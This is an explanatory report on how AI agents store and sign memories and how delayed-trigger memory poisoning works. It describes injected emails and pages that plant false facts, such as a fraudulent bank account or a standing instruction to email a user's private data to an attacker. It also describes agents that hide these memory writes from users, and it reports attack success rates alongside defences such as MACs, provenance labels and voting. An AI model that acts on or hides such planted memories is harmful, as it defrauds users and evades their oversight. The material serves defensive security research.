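# Keeping AI agent memory verifiable as keys, models and policies change

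## Agent memory, digital signatures and what changes over months

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, such as a mail client or a payments system. It reads a request, calls a tool, reads the result, and continues until it has finished the task. The model works from its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once, and keeps none of that text when a session ends. Agent memory is text or data that an agent stores in one session and can retrieve in later ones. Anthropic's developer guide *Using agent memory* lists the usual contents of memory as user preferences, project conventions, prior mistakes and domain context.

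Operators have good reason to give agents a memory. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) cites a benchmark of interdependent tasks spread over several sessions. Agents with an active memory completed over 80% of the tasks, while a system that relied on a long context window alone completed roughly 45%. With such a memory, an agent may act in September on a sentence it stored in January. By then, its operator may have replaced the key that signed the sentence, the model that reads it and the rules about what the agent may do with it. Anyone deciding how far to trust the sentence has to rely on whatever evidence somebody kept at the time.

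### How an agent writes, stores, retrieves and uses a memory

Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the documentation for a deployed system, includes an example of a model reading its memory. A user asks for help with a customer-service ticket. The model requests a listing of its memory directory, which contains one file of service guidelines and one of refund policies. It opens the guidelines, finds an instruction to address customers by their first name, and helps with the ticket on that basis. The model only requests operations (view, create, replace, insert, delete or rename). The developer's application carries them out and returns the results, so it is the natural place to sign a memory when it is stored and check the signature when it is read.

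Du puts the cycle into two formulas, which in simplified form are:

- action = π(input, R(M, input), goals)
- new M = U(M, input, action, feedback, reward)

M is the memory, R the operation that reads from it, U the operation that updates it, and π the model that chooses what to do. What the agent retrieves shapes its action, and the action shapes what it stores next, so a single bad entry can affect many later steps. Du also stresses that, besides appending entries, U in a well-designed system summarises, removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes.

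Writing happens in several ways. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, separate four:

- An explicit instruction tells the agent to remember something.
- The system prompt, meaning the developer's standing instructions, tells the agent to save whatever seems relevant, and the agent judges each piece of incoming text against that.
- The software compresses a long conversation into memory when the context window fills up or the session ends.
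- The agent turns a task it has just completed into a reusable procedure.

Only the explicit instruction stores what somebody dictated. In the other cases the model chooses the content.

An agent's memory system may rewrite what it stores. ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, saved notes during a conversation, mostly when the user gave a strong cue such as "remember". According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a background process has also drawn on past chats since 2025 to curate the memories, and the 2026 version revises them as time passes. For example, "the user is going to Singapore in July" becomes "the user went to Singapore in July 2026". This helps the user but creates a problem for anyone checking signatures, because a signature on the original note is not valid for the revised one, and the original may no longer exist.

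Many systems retrieve memories by converting each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that places texts of similar meaning close together. The store returns the entries nearest to the current request. Du points out that a user who asks "Why did that crash?" needs the crash log from two sessions ago, which may not be the most similar entry in the store. Similarity alone also doesn't account for who wrote an entry or when, although some systems add filters for dates and types.

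In the use step, the software places the retrieved text in the context window along with the request, and the model reads everything there as one sequence. Dash and colleagues point out that nothing in the structure of that sequence separates instructions from data. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) adds two phases to the cycle, sharing memories between agents and removing or rolling back bad ones.

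### Kinds of memory

Researchers have not settled on a vocabulary for agent memory. Some borrow the terms episodic memory (particular events) and semantic memory (general knowledge) from psychology, while others speak of experience and facts. Most of what an agent keeps falls into five kinds.

*Facts about the user* can be conclusions the agent drew, even when they are as short as "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY". In Du's example, the agent infers this preference after the user corrects its date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February. *Records of past work* describe what the agent did on a task and how it turned out, and the agent consults them to repeat a success or avoid a failure. *Procedures* are stored instructions or code. Voyager, an agent that plays the game Minecraft, saves each routine it has verified as runnable JavaScript and combines these routines for new tasks. Dash and colleagues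 consider procedures more damaging to corrupt because they govern execution directly.

Summaries lose details. Du imagines an agent that has 50 interactions a day and software that condenses its first week at least three times. A first-day instruction such as "never call the production database directly" may survive one round of condensing, but rare, important details like this tend to vanish by the third. Summaries can also introduce errors. Lin and colleagues observe that even a summariser authorised to write to memory can turn a user's tentative claim into an apparent fact.

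*Retrieved documents* are a borderline case of agent memory. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agent memory, which persists and changes with the agent's experience, from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model consults a largely static body of reference text. The distinction becomes less clear once an agent saves what it looked up. A passage from a stranger's email can then be stored alongside the user's own instructions, and Dash and colleagues find no robust mechanism in current systems for tracking where an entry came from.

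All of these are text, or close to it, so each entry can have its own fingerprint and signature. Some experimental systems instead hold memory as numbers inside the model's working state. Lin and colleagues describe one in which every update modifies a single matrix. A fingerprint of the whole matrix would still reveal tampering, but it would not correspond to any one memory.

### Hashes, signatures, MACs, certificates and Merkle trees

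A *hash* is a short fingerprint of data, computed with a public formula. Nobody can feasibly find different data with the same hash. SHA-256, a common formula, gives 64 hexadecimal characters for an input of any length. Adding one zero to the figure in "Never pay more than £5,000 without asking." produces a new hash with no visible relation to the old one. Anthropic's *Memories*, a reference page for programmers, documents a SHA-256 hash on every stored memory, which anyone with the text can recompute. A program can also make an update conditional on that hash, so the server rejects the change if someone else has edited the memory in the meantime.

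A hash stored beside the text can't reveal a change made by someone who can rewrite both, because the two will still match. A change history helps. Anthropic's *Memory Versions* documents a system in which every change adds an entry naming the user, API key, service account or agent session responsible. If an agent made the change, the entry names the session but not the person who started it, so an investigator has to look that person up separately. Anyone relying on the history must also trust the company that keeps it.

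A *digital signature* removes some of that dependence. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Suppose the agent's software hashes the £5,000 sentence, signs the hash with the private key and stores the signature with the memory. In July an auditor can check the signature without knowing any secret. Under the US federal standard, NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the verifier needs the claimed signer's public key and the same hash function that the signer used. The check fails if anyone has added the zero since signing, but it would succeed if the sentence was already false when it was signed. In the standard's abstract, Chen, Moody and colleagues (2023) write that signatures can detect changes and authenticate the signer, and that the recipient can also show one to a third party as evidence of who signed.

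A *message authentication code*, or MAC, does a similar job with one secret key that both makes and checks the tag. A server tags the £5,000 sentence in January, and in July it recomputes the tag with the same key and compares the two. *SMSR* (2026), a proposed defence for agent memory, works this way and lets only entries with valid tags reach the model. MACs are fast and simple, but anyone who holds the key to check a tag can also make one, so a tag cannot settle a dispute between an auditor with the key and the server's owner. In SMSR's design, replacing the key also invalidates every earlier memory, which the paper treats as an acceptable tradeoff for limiting what an old key can do.

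A public key is only a number, so the verifier needs some reason to believe it belongs to a particular agent. A *certificate* is a statement, signed by an issuer the verifier already trusts, that links a public key to a name for a stated period. For example, a company's security office might certify that a key belongs to the accounts agent from 1 January to 31 March. An auditor who trusts the office then needs only the office's public key to check the certificate and accept the agent's key.

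Signatures protect entries one at a time, and an attacker who deletes a signed memory outright breaks none of the others. A *Merkle tree* ties many records together. Take four memories with hashes h1 to h4. Hash them in pairs, then hash the results:

- h12 = H(h1, h2)
- h34 = H(h3, h4)
- root = H(h12, h34)

Changing any of the four memories changes the root. To prove that memory 3 is in the tree, its keeper provides the memory, h4 and h12. The verifier hashes the memory, combines the result with h4 to get h34, combines that with h12, and compares the final hash with the root it already holds. A proof needs two extra hashes for four memories and about twenty for a million.

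*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) combines several of these tools. Each writer, whether user, agent or tool, has its own signing key, and the hash of every signed entry goes into an append-only log covered by a Merkle tree. The signature covers the text of the memory, the writer's name, a hash of the source data, a hash of the prompt at the time of writing, a timestamp, and a list of the earlier entries that contributed to this one. The writer's system records the timestamp, so an outsider who wants to rely on the date needs independent evidence for it. The design assumes that an attacker cannot reach the private keys or the stored root.

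### What changes: keys, models and policies

*Keys.* Operators replace signing keys on a schedule, a practice called key rotation, partly to limit how long a stolen key stays useful. After a rotation, a verifier that has only the current public key will reject every older signature, including valid ones. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example record of a memory that dates from 17 March 2026 and expires a year later. The memory is a preference for one software-testing tool over another, and its signing certificate is labelled "2026Q1". If that label marks the certificate's lifetime, the memory outlasts the certificate by nearly twelve months. The paper offers the record as an illustration, not a tested design, but a system built on the same pattern would have this problem within weeks.

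Replacing an agent's model leaves its stored memories and their signatures unchanged, but the new model may interpret and act on those memories differently. Operators often cannot avoid the change, because providers retire old models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists eight Claude models retired on six dates in 2026, including two on 15 June. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, exactly a year after the date in its identifier. The company gives at least 60 days' notice for public models and advises customers to test replacements well before the retirement date, after which requests to the old model fail.

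*Policies.* A memory that met every requirement when the agent wrote it can become unusable under a new rule. Historical validity is therefore separate from present admissibility. A record is historically valid if somebody properly made it under the keys and rules then in force, and presently admissible if the agent may use it now, for this purpose, under current rules. Checking historical validity requires some record of which rules applied. The example audit log in *Clawed and Dangerous* records the version number of the policy behind each decision.

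### An invented example

The following case is invented. It concerns a company whose accounts agent signs each memory with its own key.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 January | A user tells the agent never to pay more than £5,000 without asking. The agent stores the instruction. |
| 12 January | The agent summarises an emailed invoice and stores a new bank account for a supplier. The account is false. |
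| 1 April | The company replaces the agent's signing key. |
| 15 June | The company replaces the model that runs the agent. |
| 1 August | A new policy requires payment details to come from a confirmed source. |
| 20 September | The user asks the agent to pay the supplier. |

The two January memories have equally valid signatures from the same key, but one records what the user said and the other records, in the agent's words, what an unknown sender wrote. Storing the second is a case of memory poisoning, which means causing an agent to store content that will later steer it towards an attacker's goal. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) opens with a similar example, in which an email falsely claims that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that stores the preference may go on leaking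 them long after the email has left its context window.

By 20 September, checking either signature requires the old public key and a reason to trust it. A model that took no part in the January sessions has to work out whether "never more than £5,000" applies to each payment or to a day's total. The August policy applies to the bank account, whose source nobody has confirmed, but not to the spending limit. If the company had used MACs, as SMSR does, the rotation on 1 April would have cut off both the user's limit and the false account.

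A search for entries similar to "pay the supplier" will very likely return the bank account, because that memory is about the supplier. The £5,000 limit isn't about a supplier, so the search may not return it, depending on how the store ranks its entries. The request to pay is a delayed trigger, which is a later and often ordinary request that retrieves a dormant poisoned memory and sets off its effect. It comes from the same user who set the limit, 251 days after the false account was stored.

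## Poisoned memories that act long after they are written

The false bank account in the invented example is a case of delayed-trigger memory poisoning. An attacker gets an agent to store harmful content in one session, and the content has no effect until a later request leads the agent to retrieve and act on it. The attacker needs no access to the memory store and plays no part in the later session.

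*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this attack called sleeper memory poisoning. The attacker controls something the assistant will read, such as a document, webpage or code repository, and uses it to plant a made-up fact about the user in the assistant's memory. In a mild case, a marketing page causes the assistant to record that the user prefers a certain brand of drink. In a worse one, the assistant records that the user always wants exported files uploaded to an outside server.

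### How it differs from related attacks

*Prompt injection* means planting instructions in material a model reads, so that the model takes them for commands. Usually the planted text has to be in the context window when the damage happens, so closing the session ends the attack. Most delayed attacks also begin with a prompt injection, but its only immediate effect is a write to memory. By the time any harm occurs, the model sees only the stored note and not the text that planted it. *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) points out that software typically places retrieved memories in the system prompt, which developers train models to trust. A poisoned memory can therefore get past defences that treat only emails and webpages as untrusted.

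An attacker can also poison a fixed reference library that a model consults by adding a false page, which stays as the attacker wrote it. An agent's memory is harder to poison because the system selects what to keep and rewrites much of it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, built an attack for such systems after finding that earlier methods wrongly assumed everything said to an agent goes straight into storage. Their attack ties the harmful content to a trigger phrase, in wording that tends to survive rewriting, and it succeeded in up to 95% of trials. It works only if the phrase appears again later, either in the user's own words or in a document the agent reads.

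A *backdoor in model weights* comes from tampering with a model's training so that the model misbehaves whenever a particular cue appears in its input. Everyone who uses the model is exposed to the backdoor, and clearing an agent's memory doesn't remove it. A poisoned memory affects only the agents that share the store, and deleting it ends the attack unless an agent has copied it into other entries.

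### Three stages, and why their rates have to be combined

For the attack to work, the agent must write the false memory, retrieve it later, and then act on it:

P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved, given written) × P(acted on, given retrieved)

Many of the headline figures in this field describe only one of these factors. The 99.8% that Pulipaka and colleagues report for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is a write rate, the share of attempts in which a judge model found the attacker's meaning in the stored memory. They paired realistic documents, such as news articles, legal filings and code, with 700 attacker goals. Of these goals, 500 were to change what the assistant says or assumes about the user, and 200 were to change what it does with its tools. They used a reusable attack template, which they found by having one model propose candidates and another criticise the failures.

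They then tested 400 of the goals in new sessions, with the document gone. Half of the new requests were about the subject of the planted memory. The table gives their results for conversational goals and related requests, in the setup where the model wrote its own memories and a separate program chose which to retrieve.

| Model | Written | Retrieved | Acted on | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 94% | 42% | 39% |
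| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 92% | 54% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 91% | 69% | 40% |

The last column is the product of the other three, and is only an estimate because the rates come from different samples. By this estimate, the attack is about equally likely to work on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, although GPT-5.4 stored nearly every poisoned memory and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored fewer than two-thirds. Comparing the two models only on how often they store poisoned memories would therefore be misleading about the risk.

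Pulipaka and colleagues also calculated combined rates for all six models they tested. For related requests, the whole attack worked in 41.0–73.9% of conversational cases and 3.0–66.0% of cases that called for an action. For unrelated requests, the rates were at most 1.0% and 5.0%, respectively. Much of that drop occurred because the program retrieved a planted memory for at least 90% of related requests but at most 18% of unrelated ones. Some assistants put every stored memory into the context window, which makes retrieval, the second stage, automatic.

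MPBench, a benchmark by Dash and colleagues, needs similar care. Its average attack success rate of 50.46% is the share of trials in which a malicious instruction reached memory, whether or not the agent later acted on it. Of those stored instructions, 41.05% showed up in the agent's behaviour in a follow-up session, a figure that covers retrieval and action together. Multiplying the two gives about 21%, which doesn't describe either agent in the study. OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on the user's own files and accounts, stored 34.25% of the instructions and later followed 17.40% of those. Hermes, another personal agent, stored 66.67% and later followed 64.70% of those. When the rates are multiplied for each type of attack and then averaged, the whole attack worked about 5% of the time on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes.

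The gap comes largely from how the two agents handle memory. Hermes saves memories more freely and loads them at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves a memory only when it decides to search. Both ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the comparison is weak evidence about other models. The benchmark has 3,240 test cases. In those involving email, Slack or web browsing, the researchers put the malicious text directly into the context window, labelled as external data, whereas a deployed agent would have fetched it with a tool.

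*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes another attack with this kind of gap, with injection at about 98% and activation at about 60%.

### Hiding the write from the user

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful only if the agent stores the false memory, its reply gives no sign of this, and the memory changes the agent's behaviour in a later session. The paper includes the second condition because an agent that announces "I've saved the supplier's new bank details" gives the user a chance to object.

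Their setup is closer to real use than most. An agent reads its mail from a working mail server, and the inbox holds harmless messages plus one from the attacker. MemGhost, a small model the researchers trained for the purpose, writes that message in a single attempt with no feedback from the target. In background runs, where a scheduler has the agent check the mail while the user is away, the attack succeeded on 87.5% of 56 test cases against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and 71.4% against an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the user asked the agent to check the mail, the rates were 75.0% and 48.2%.

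The choice of test cases pushes these numbers up. The researchers drafted 200 cases, inserted each false memory directly into OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and kept only the 108 that produced the intended behaviour. This is sensible for studying the earlier stages, but it means the third stage had already worked once for every case in the benchmark. If the 92 discarded cases had all been included and failed, the 87.5% would drop to roughly 47% of the original 200.

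In another test, the user's request ended by asking the agent to report what it had checked and done. The attack's success rate against OpenClaw fell to 1.8%. The agent still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases, but its reply nearly always revealed the attempt. Asking for a report helped less with the agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, where the attack still succeeded in 23.2% of cases. With either agent, a stored false memory remains until somebody acts on the warning and deletes it.

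### Dormancy over many sessions

The experiments described so far test a memory in one later session, whereas Piet and colleagues tested whether a poisoned memory still works after many sessions. In their attack, a single email plants an instruction that does nothing until the user brings up tax, health, money, a legal matter or identity documents. The agent then emails the attacker what the user said. They built a simulated email assistant, poisoned it once, ran up to 100 harmless sessions, and then had the user raise the sensitive topic. They counted the attack as successful only if the attacker received the user's personal information.

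After 100 sessions, the attack worked in 80–100% of trials with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15–85% with GPT-5-mini, depending on the type of memory. The rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 100% when the memory kept past conversations in the context window. When the memory was an explicit list of saved notes, the attack worked in 85% of trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15% with GPT-5-mini. Success rates fluctuated across the different waiting times but showed no steady decline.

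These figures are uncertain, since each rests on five topics with four test cases apiece. Success also varied widely when the researchers repeated the 100-session test 20 times for two of the memory types, with the harmless conversations in a different order each time. The standard deviation was 43% for a searchable store of past conversations and 33% for conversations kept in the context window. With the context window, the attack worked every time in 14 of the 20 orderings and much less often in the other six. The attacker also had unusual advantages, including full knowledge of the agent's system prompt, memory design and tools, and an automated search that refined each email against a copy of the agent.

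MemoryDojo, the benchmark from Yang and colleagues, produced more mixed results. It consists of 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack. The researchers added a malicious instruction to one tool result, usually in the first session, then tracked it through five open-source memory systems as the agent continued its ordinary tasks. The table shows results for sequences within a single domain, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent's model and an attack not tuned to the memory system.

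| Memory system | Runs where the agent stored it | Later sessions where the agent retrieved it | Later sessions where the agent acted on it | Runs with at least one later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |

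Multiplying these columns together would count failures at the earlier stages twice, because the retrieval and action figures cover all later sessions, including those in runs where the agent stored nothing.

Four of the five systems stored the instruction almost every time, but its later effect depended on each system's design. In one banking run, Graphiti kept an exact copy of the malicious text, but its search returned only short facts extracted from past sessions, which did not include the instruction. When the researchers tuned the attack to each memory system, the agent acted on the instruction in more later sessions with all five. With A-MEM, the tuned attack had at least one later effect in 71.0% of runs.

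Yang and colleagues also looked at how the effect changes over mixed sequences of up to 60 sessions. In four of the systems, the agent acted on the instruction less often after 30 sessions than in the first ten. In Letta, the rate stayed at about 15%, which fits with the system supplying a core set of memories in every session.

The attack weakened further when the researchers loaded each system with an average of 48 harmless conversations before introducing the malicious instruction. Letta retrieved the instruction in 7.9% of later sessions, down from 55.7%, and the agent never acted on it. With Memora, the agent acted on it in only 5.3% of later sessions, but 45.2% of runs had at least one later effect. The share of runs matters more when an attacker needs only one fraudulent payment.

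It is not clear why *Trojan Hippo* found no such decline. Part of the explanation is probably that its tests always ended with a question on the topic that triggered the planted instruction, while the later tasks in MemoryDojo were whatever came next in the sequence. The two studies also used different systems and models. Together, their results suggest that a poisoned memory neither reliably fades with use nor reliably lasts.

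### Malicious memories that look ordinary

The false bank account in the invented example contains no command. Dash and colleagues call such content a weak-signal attack, because nothing in the text marks it as an attack. Strong-signal attacks use recognisable language, such as an instruction to remember something. Other weak-signal examples are a made-up company policy and a fake record of a successful task. OpenClaw stored 8.33% of the made-up facts and policies, while Hermes stored 64.50%.

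Prompt-injection filters have trouble detecting weak-signal attacks. PromptArmor, the best of the four filters Dash and colleagues tried, flagged 84.44% of strong-signal attacks and 42.50% of weak-signal ones. Adapting it to memory poisoning didn't help. This seems unsurprising, since a filter that checks only the text has little to distinguish a false account number from a real one.

Instructing the model to be careful works better in some cases, but attackers can sometimes adapt. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated method to write stricter instructions about what a model may store. On Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, these instructions cut the rate at which conversational memories were written from 95.0% to 6.2%. When the researchers reran their attack search with access to the defended prompt, the rate rose to 64.6%. With the same instructions, the rate stayed at zero under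 both attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Piet and colleagues tested a rule based on where a memory came from, regardless of its content. Their software labels every memory the agent writes after reading outside mail in a session. If a later session retrieves a labelled memory, the software blocks outgoing email for the rest of that session. The attack then failed in every configuration, and the researchers prove that it must. The rule has a serious drawback, because reading the inbox also triggers the block, so the agent cannot read a message and answer it in the same session unless the user steps in. Still, the result suggests that recording a memory's source can stop an attack that the memory's wording would not reveal.

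### Attempts outside the laboratory

Companies have already tried to plant memories in other people's assistants. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts that attempted this, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. Many were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a pre-filled prompt to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. The most aggressive prompts included whole passages of marketing copy.

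Every case involved a real business, and one was a security vendor. The businesses apparently wanted to be recommended more often, much as companies try to rank higher in search results. Free tools make the buttons easy to add. Several prompts promoted health or financial sites, where a biased recommendation could do serious harm.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many succeeded. Its researchers used a fictional website to show that such a link could place an entry in an assistant's saved memories. They say the effect varied between assistants and over time, and in multiple cases they could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier in Microsoft's own Copilot. Their story of a finance chief who signs a large contract because of a planted recommendation is hypothetical. The report is therefore good evidence of attempts but weak evidence of their effects.

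The method also makes such a memory harder to trace later. The link fills in the user's message box, so the prompt reaches the assistant as if the user had typed it. The user would therefore appear as the source in a log that records only the sender.

So far, data theft through planted memories has mostly been the work of security researchers. Piet and colleagues cite demonstrations against ChatGPT and Gemini in which a planted memory caused the chatbot to send private data to an outsider. They describe most of these attacks as proofs of concept that appeared briefly before the companies patched the flaw.

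### How long the studies waited

All five of the main studies counted the delay in sessions. None of them measured it in days or months.

| Study | Delay before the test | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues | One new session | The agent stores, retrieves and acts on the memory (combined rate) |
| Dash and colleagues | One follow-up session | The agent stores the instruction; a separate rate covers its later effect |
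| Zhang and colleagues | One later session | The agent stores the memory, does not reveal it, and later acts on it |
| Piet and colleagues | Up to 100 harmless sessions | The attacker receives the user's data |
| Yang and colleagues | Sequences of up to 60 sessions | The agent carries out the attacker's goal in a later session |

How much time 100 sessions represents depends on the user. It is 20 weeks for somebody who opens one session each working day, and two days for an office agent that handles 50 requests a day, each in its own session. A session count captures one effect of time on a memory, the accumulation of other memories around it, which MemoryDojo suggests matters a good deal.

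Other changes happen as time passes. Some memory systems let entries expire after a set date or favour recent ones in a search. ChatGPT's background process rewrites memories over time, and it might drop a planted memory or restate it so that it sounds more settled. Zhang and colleagues say they did not model how memories decay or merge over weeks of continuous use. Real users also notice odd behaviour, correct it and occasionally clear out their saved memories, but the simulated users in these tests do none of this.

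A poisoned memory might still work after months, because nothing in the three stages requires the trigger to come soon and a note in a file doesn't degrade with age. But at present this is an extrapolation from tests in which the delay was a number of sessions, not months. In the invented example, the company replaces its signing key, its model and its policy before the September request arrives. None of the five studies set out to test how any of those changes affects a dormant memory.

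## What a valid signature on a memory proves

When the accounts agent in the invented example retrieves the false bank account on 20 September, its software can check the signature with the old public key. The check will succeed because the agent signed that text in January and nobody has altered it since. The valid signature doesn't show that the account is safe to pay, though a manager who hears about it could easily think it does. That conclusion combines four claims, and the signature supports only two of them.

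| Claim | The user's £5,000 limit | The false bank account |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity: the text is unchanged since signing | The signature proves it | The signature proves it |
| Authorship: a known party, the accounts agent, wrote it | The signature proves it | The signature proves it |
| Truth: what it states is correct | The user did set this limit, but the signature doesn't show that | False |
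| Authority: it may direct a payment | The user may set limits, but the signature doesn't show that | An unknown sender may not change a supplier's account |

Authorship needs more care than integrity, because the signer of a memory may not be the speaker it quotes. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) uses one field for whoever vouches for a record and another for the speaker it quotes. Only the party vouching for the record signs it, and that signature covers both fields. In the example, the accounts agent vouches for both memories, and neither the user nor the supplier has signed anything. The separate keys in Ouyang and Hou's design would let the user's own key sign the limit. A MAC would show only that some holder of the shared key wrote the memory.

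### Why a signature cannot establish truth

Alpay and Alpay give a short proof that a signature cannot establish whether a statement is true. In our example, the supplier may really have changed banks, or a fraudster may have made up the account. The agent reads the same email in both cases, writes the same memory and signs it with the same key. A verifier that has only the signed memory therefore receives identical input and cannot be certain of answering correctly in both cases. It could phone the supplier, but then the evidence would come from the call.

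Designers of other signing systems accept the same limit. C2PA (2025) sets standards for signed histories of photos, videos and documents. Its credentials show that a history is well formed, that nobody has tampered with it, and that the signer is on a trusted list, but C2PA says they do not judge whether the history is "true". *MutMem* (2026), a scheme that signs changes to how readily an agent retrieves a memory, also separates authorisation from correctness.

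*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) measures what happens when a system relies on signatures alone. In the attack, someone takes over a plugin that is allowed to write memories, so the false notes it writes have valid signatures. Each note says that the agent has already done a safety check, such as validating the source of a medical record, so the agent skips it. With a signature check modelled on SMSR, the attack worked in 99–100% of trials on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, about as often as with no defence. On Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, carefully reworded notes worked in 44% of trials with or without the check.

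### Authority is separate from truth

*SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a webpage that says a product has been approved. A memory recording what the page says is accurate, but the page cannot approve anything on the user's behalf. The harm comes when the agent later treats the claim as the user's own decision. Similarly, even if the emailed account in the running example were genuine, an email from an unknown sender would not entitle the agent to pay into it. Conversely, a user with full authority over payments can mistype an account number.

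Alpay and Alpay solve this by keeping permissions out of memory. The owner signs each policy as a separate document, and a label inside the signed data marks it as a policy, so software cannot mistake a signed memory for a policy. A diary entry that reads "I should agree" does not change the agent's permissions until the owner approves a new policy through a separate channel. Under this design, the January memory of the £5,000 limit would only record that the user asked for one. The limit would bind the agent only if the company entered it as a policy.

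### How SMSR's tags work

SMSR (Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval) addresses two kinds of attacker. The first is an outsider who can add entries to the memory database, perhaps through a misconfigured server, but does not have the secret key. The second is a legitimate user who has no special access, but whose conversations the agent saves and tags like everyone else's.

The MAC tags keep the outsider's entries from reaching the model, because those entries lack a valid tag. Each tag covers the memory's text, the session identifier and the time, and the chance of forging a tag without the key is at most 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

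*SMSR* tested an agent that answers staff questions at an invented company on 15 policy matters, such as expense limits and the deadline for reporting a data breach. The agent's memory held ten true policy entries, and the attacker added one to three false ones. An attack counted as successful if a judge model found the attacker's false claim in the agent's final answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 served as both agent and judge. Attacks with untagged entries succeeded in 93–100% of trials with no defence, 87–100% with a filter for suspicious keywords and unusual text, and 0% with the tag check.

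That zero shows that the software works, but it is little evidence of how the software would handle cleverer attackers. The software drops untagged entries regardless of their content, so better wording could not have changed the result. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, gives the same warning about a similar test, in which a check outside the model rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records. In another 42 trials, the requester held a valid permission for certain files, and in 31 of those trials it got the agent to delete files covered by that permission. The check could confirm that the permission was genuine, but not whether anyone entitled to decide wanted the files deleted.

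Tags don't stop attacks by a legitimate user, which still succeeded in 93–100% of trials in SMSR's tests with the tag check on. The false bank account is the same kind of attack. It arrived in an email from outside, but the agent wrote the memory, so the server would have tagged it.

### Voting over random subsets

SMSR's defence against tagged poison limits how much any one memory can influence the answer:

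1. The software retrieves the 20 tagged memories most similar to the question.
2. It draws five of them at random, and the model answers from those five alone. It does this five times, with a fresh draw each time.
3. A judge model labels each answer correct, malicious or neither.
4. The software returns an answer that has the most common label.

A single false memory will be missing from most of the draws. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. With one poisoned memory among the 20 candidates, the chance that a draw of five avoids it is:

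C(19, 5) / C(20, 5) = 11,628 / 15,504 = 0.75

Each draw therefore has a 0.25 chance of including the poison. To win a majority, the attacker needs it in at least three of the five draws. The chances of exactly three, four and five are:

- three: 10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² = 0.0879
- four: 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 = 0.0146
- five: 0.25⁵ = 0.0010

They add up to 10.35%. This is an upper bound on the attack's success rate because it assumes the model gives the malicious answer every time it receives the poison. The measured rate was 8.0% over 450 trials, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.8–10.9%.

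The bound gets worse quickly with more poison or fewer candidates. In the table, "identical" means the attacker planted exact copies of one false entry, and "paraphrased" means the wording varied.

| Candidates | Poisoned | Bound | Measured, identical | Measured, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 10.4% | 8.0% | not tested |
| 20 | 2 | 40.2% | not tested | not tested |
| 20 | 3 | 68.4% | not tested | not tested |
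| 11 | 1 | 41.5% | 37.8% | 43.1% |
| 12 | 2 | 81.2% | 80.0% | 83.1% |
| 13 | 3 | 94.5% | 92.7% | 96.2% |

Keeping the bound below 10% requires 39 candidates when two memories are poisoned and 57 when three are. More runs also lower the bound. With one poisoned memory among 20, eleven runs would bring it down to 3.4%. But every run needs one model call for the answer and another for the judge, so even five runs take ten calls per question instead of one. The vote also reduced accuracy on ordinary questions from 90% to 85%.

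All three results for paraphrased poison are slightly above the bound. Sampling error could explain this, but the proof also assumes that the malicious answer must win more than half the runs, while the algorithm returns the most common of three labels. Five runs could produce two malicious answers, two labelled neither and one correct, and the algorithm might break the tie in the attacker's favour. If two contaminated draws were always enough for the attacker to win, the worst case for 20 candidates would be 36.7%. With seven runs, the malicious answer could win outright with three votes if the other two labels got two each. The software could prevent this by declining to answer unless one label has more than half the votes.

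The judge is a bigger problem, because each test question came with the correct answer and the attacker's intended one, and a company wouldn't have those answers for its own agent's questions. The algorithm gives the judge only the question and the agent's answer. If the judge could spot a false account number from those alone, the vote would be unnecessary.

The vote needs a way to recognise answers that agree. Comparing exact wording doesn't work, because the false claim comes out in much the same words each time, while honest versions of "I don't know" vary. In one pass through the 15 questions, the attacker succeeded 93.3% of the time when votes were counted by identical wording, and 13.3% when the same answers were counted by the judge's labels. The 13.3% was low by chance, since 30 repetitions gave 37.8%. A model could group answers by meaning without knowing which are true, but SMSR's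 results are for the judge's labels.

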